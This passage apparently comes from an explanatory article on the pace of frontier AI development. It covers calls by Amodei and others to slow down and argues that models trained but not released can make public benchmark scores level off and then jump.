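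Permanent industry-wide limits could change the slope. In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. METR's study of Anthropic covered the weeks before and after his call, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) contrasts that call with the company's doubled pace.

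Companies can delay a release without delaying research. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and OpenAI reportedly shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If companies keep improving models that they don't release, public scores will level off while capability continues to rise. When they release one, the scores will appear to jump.
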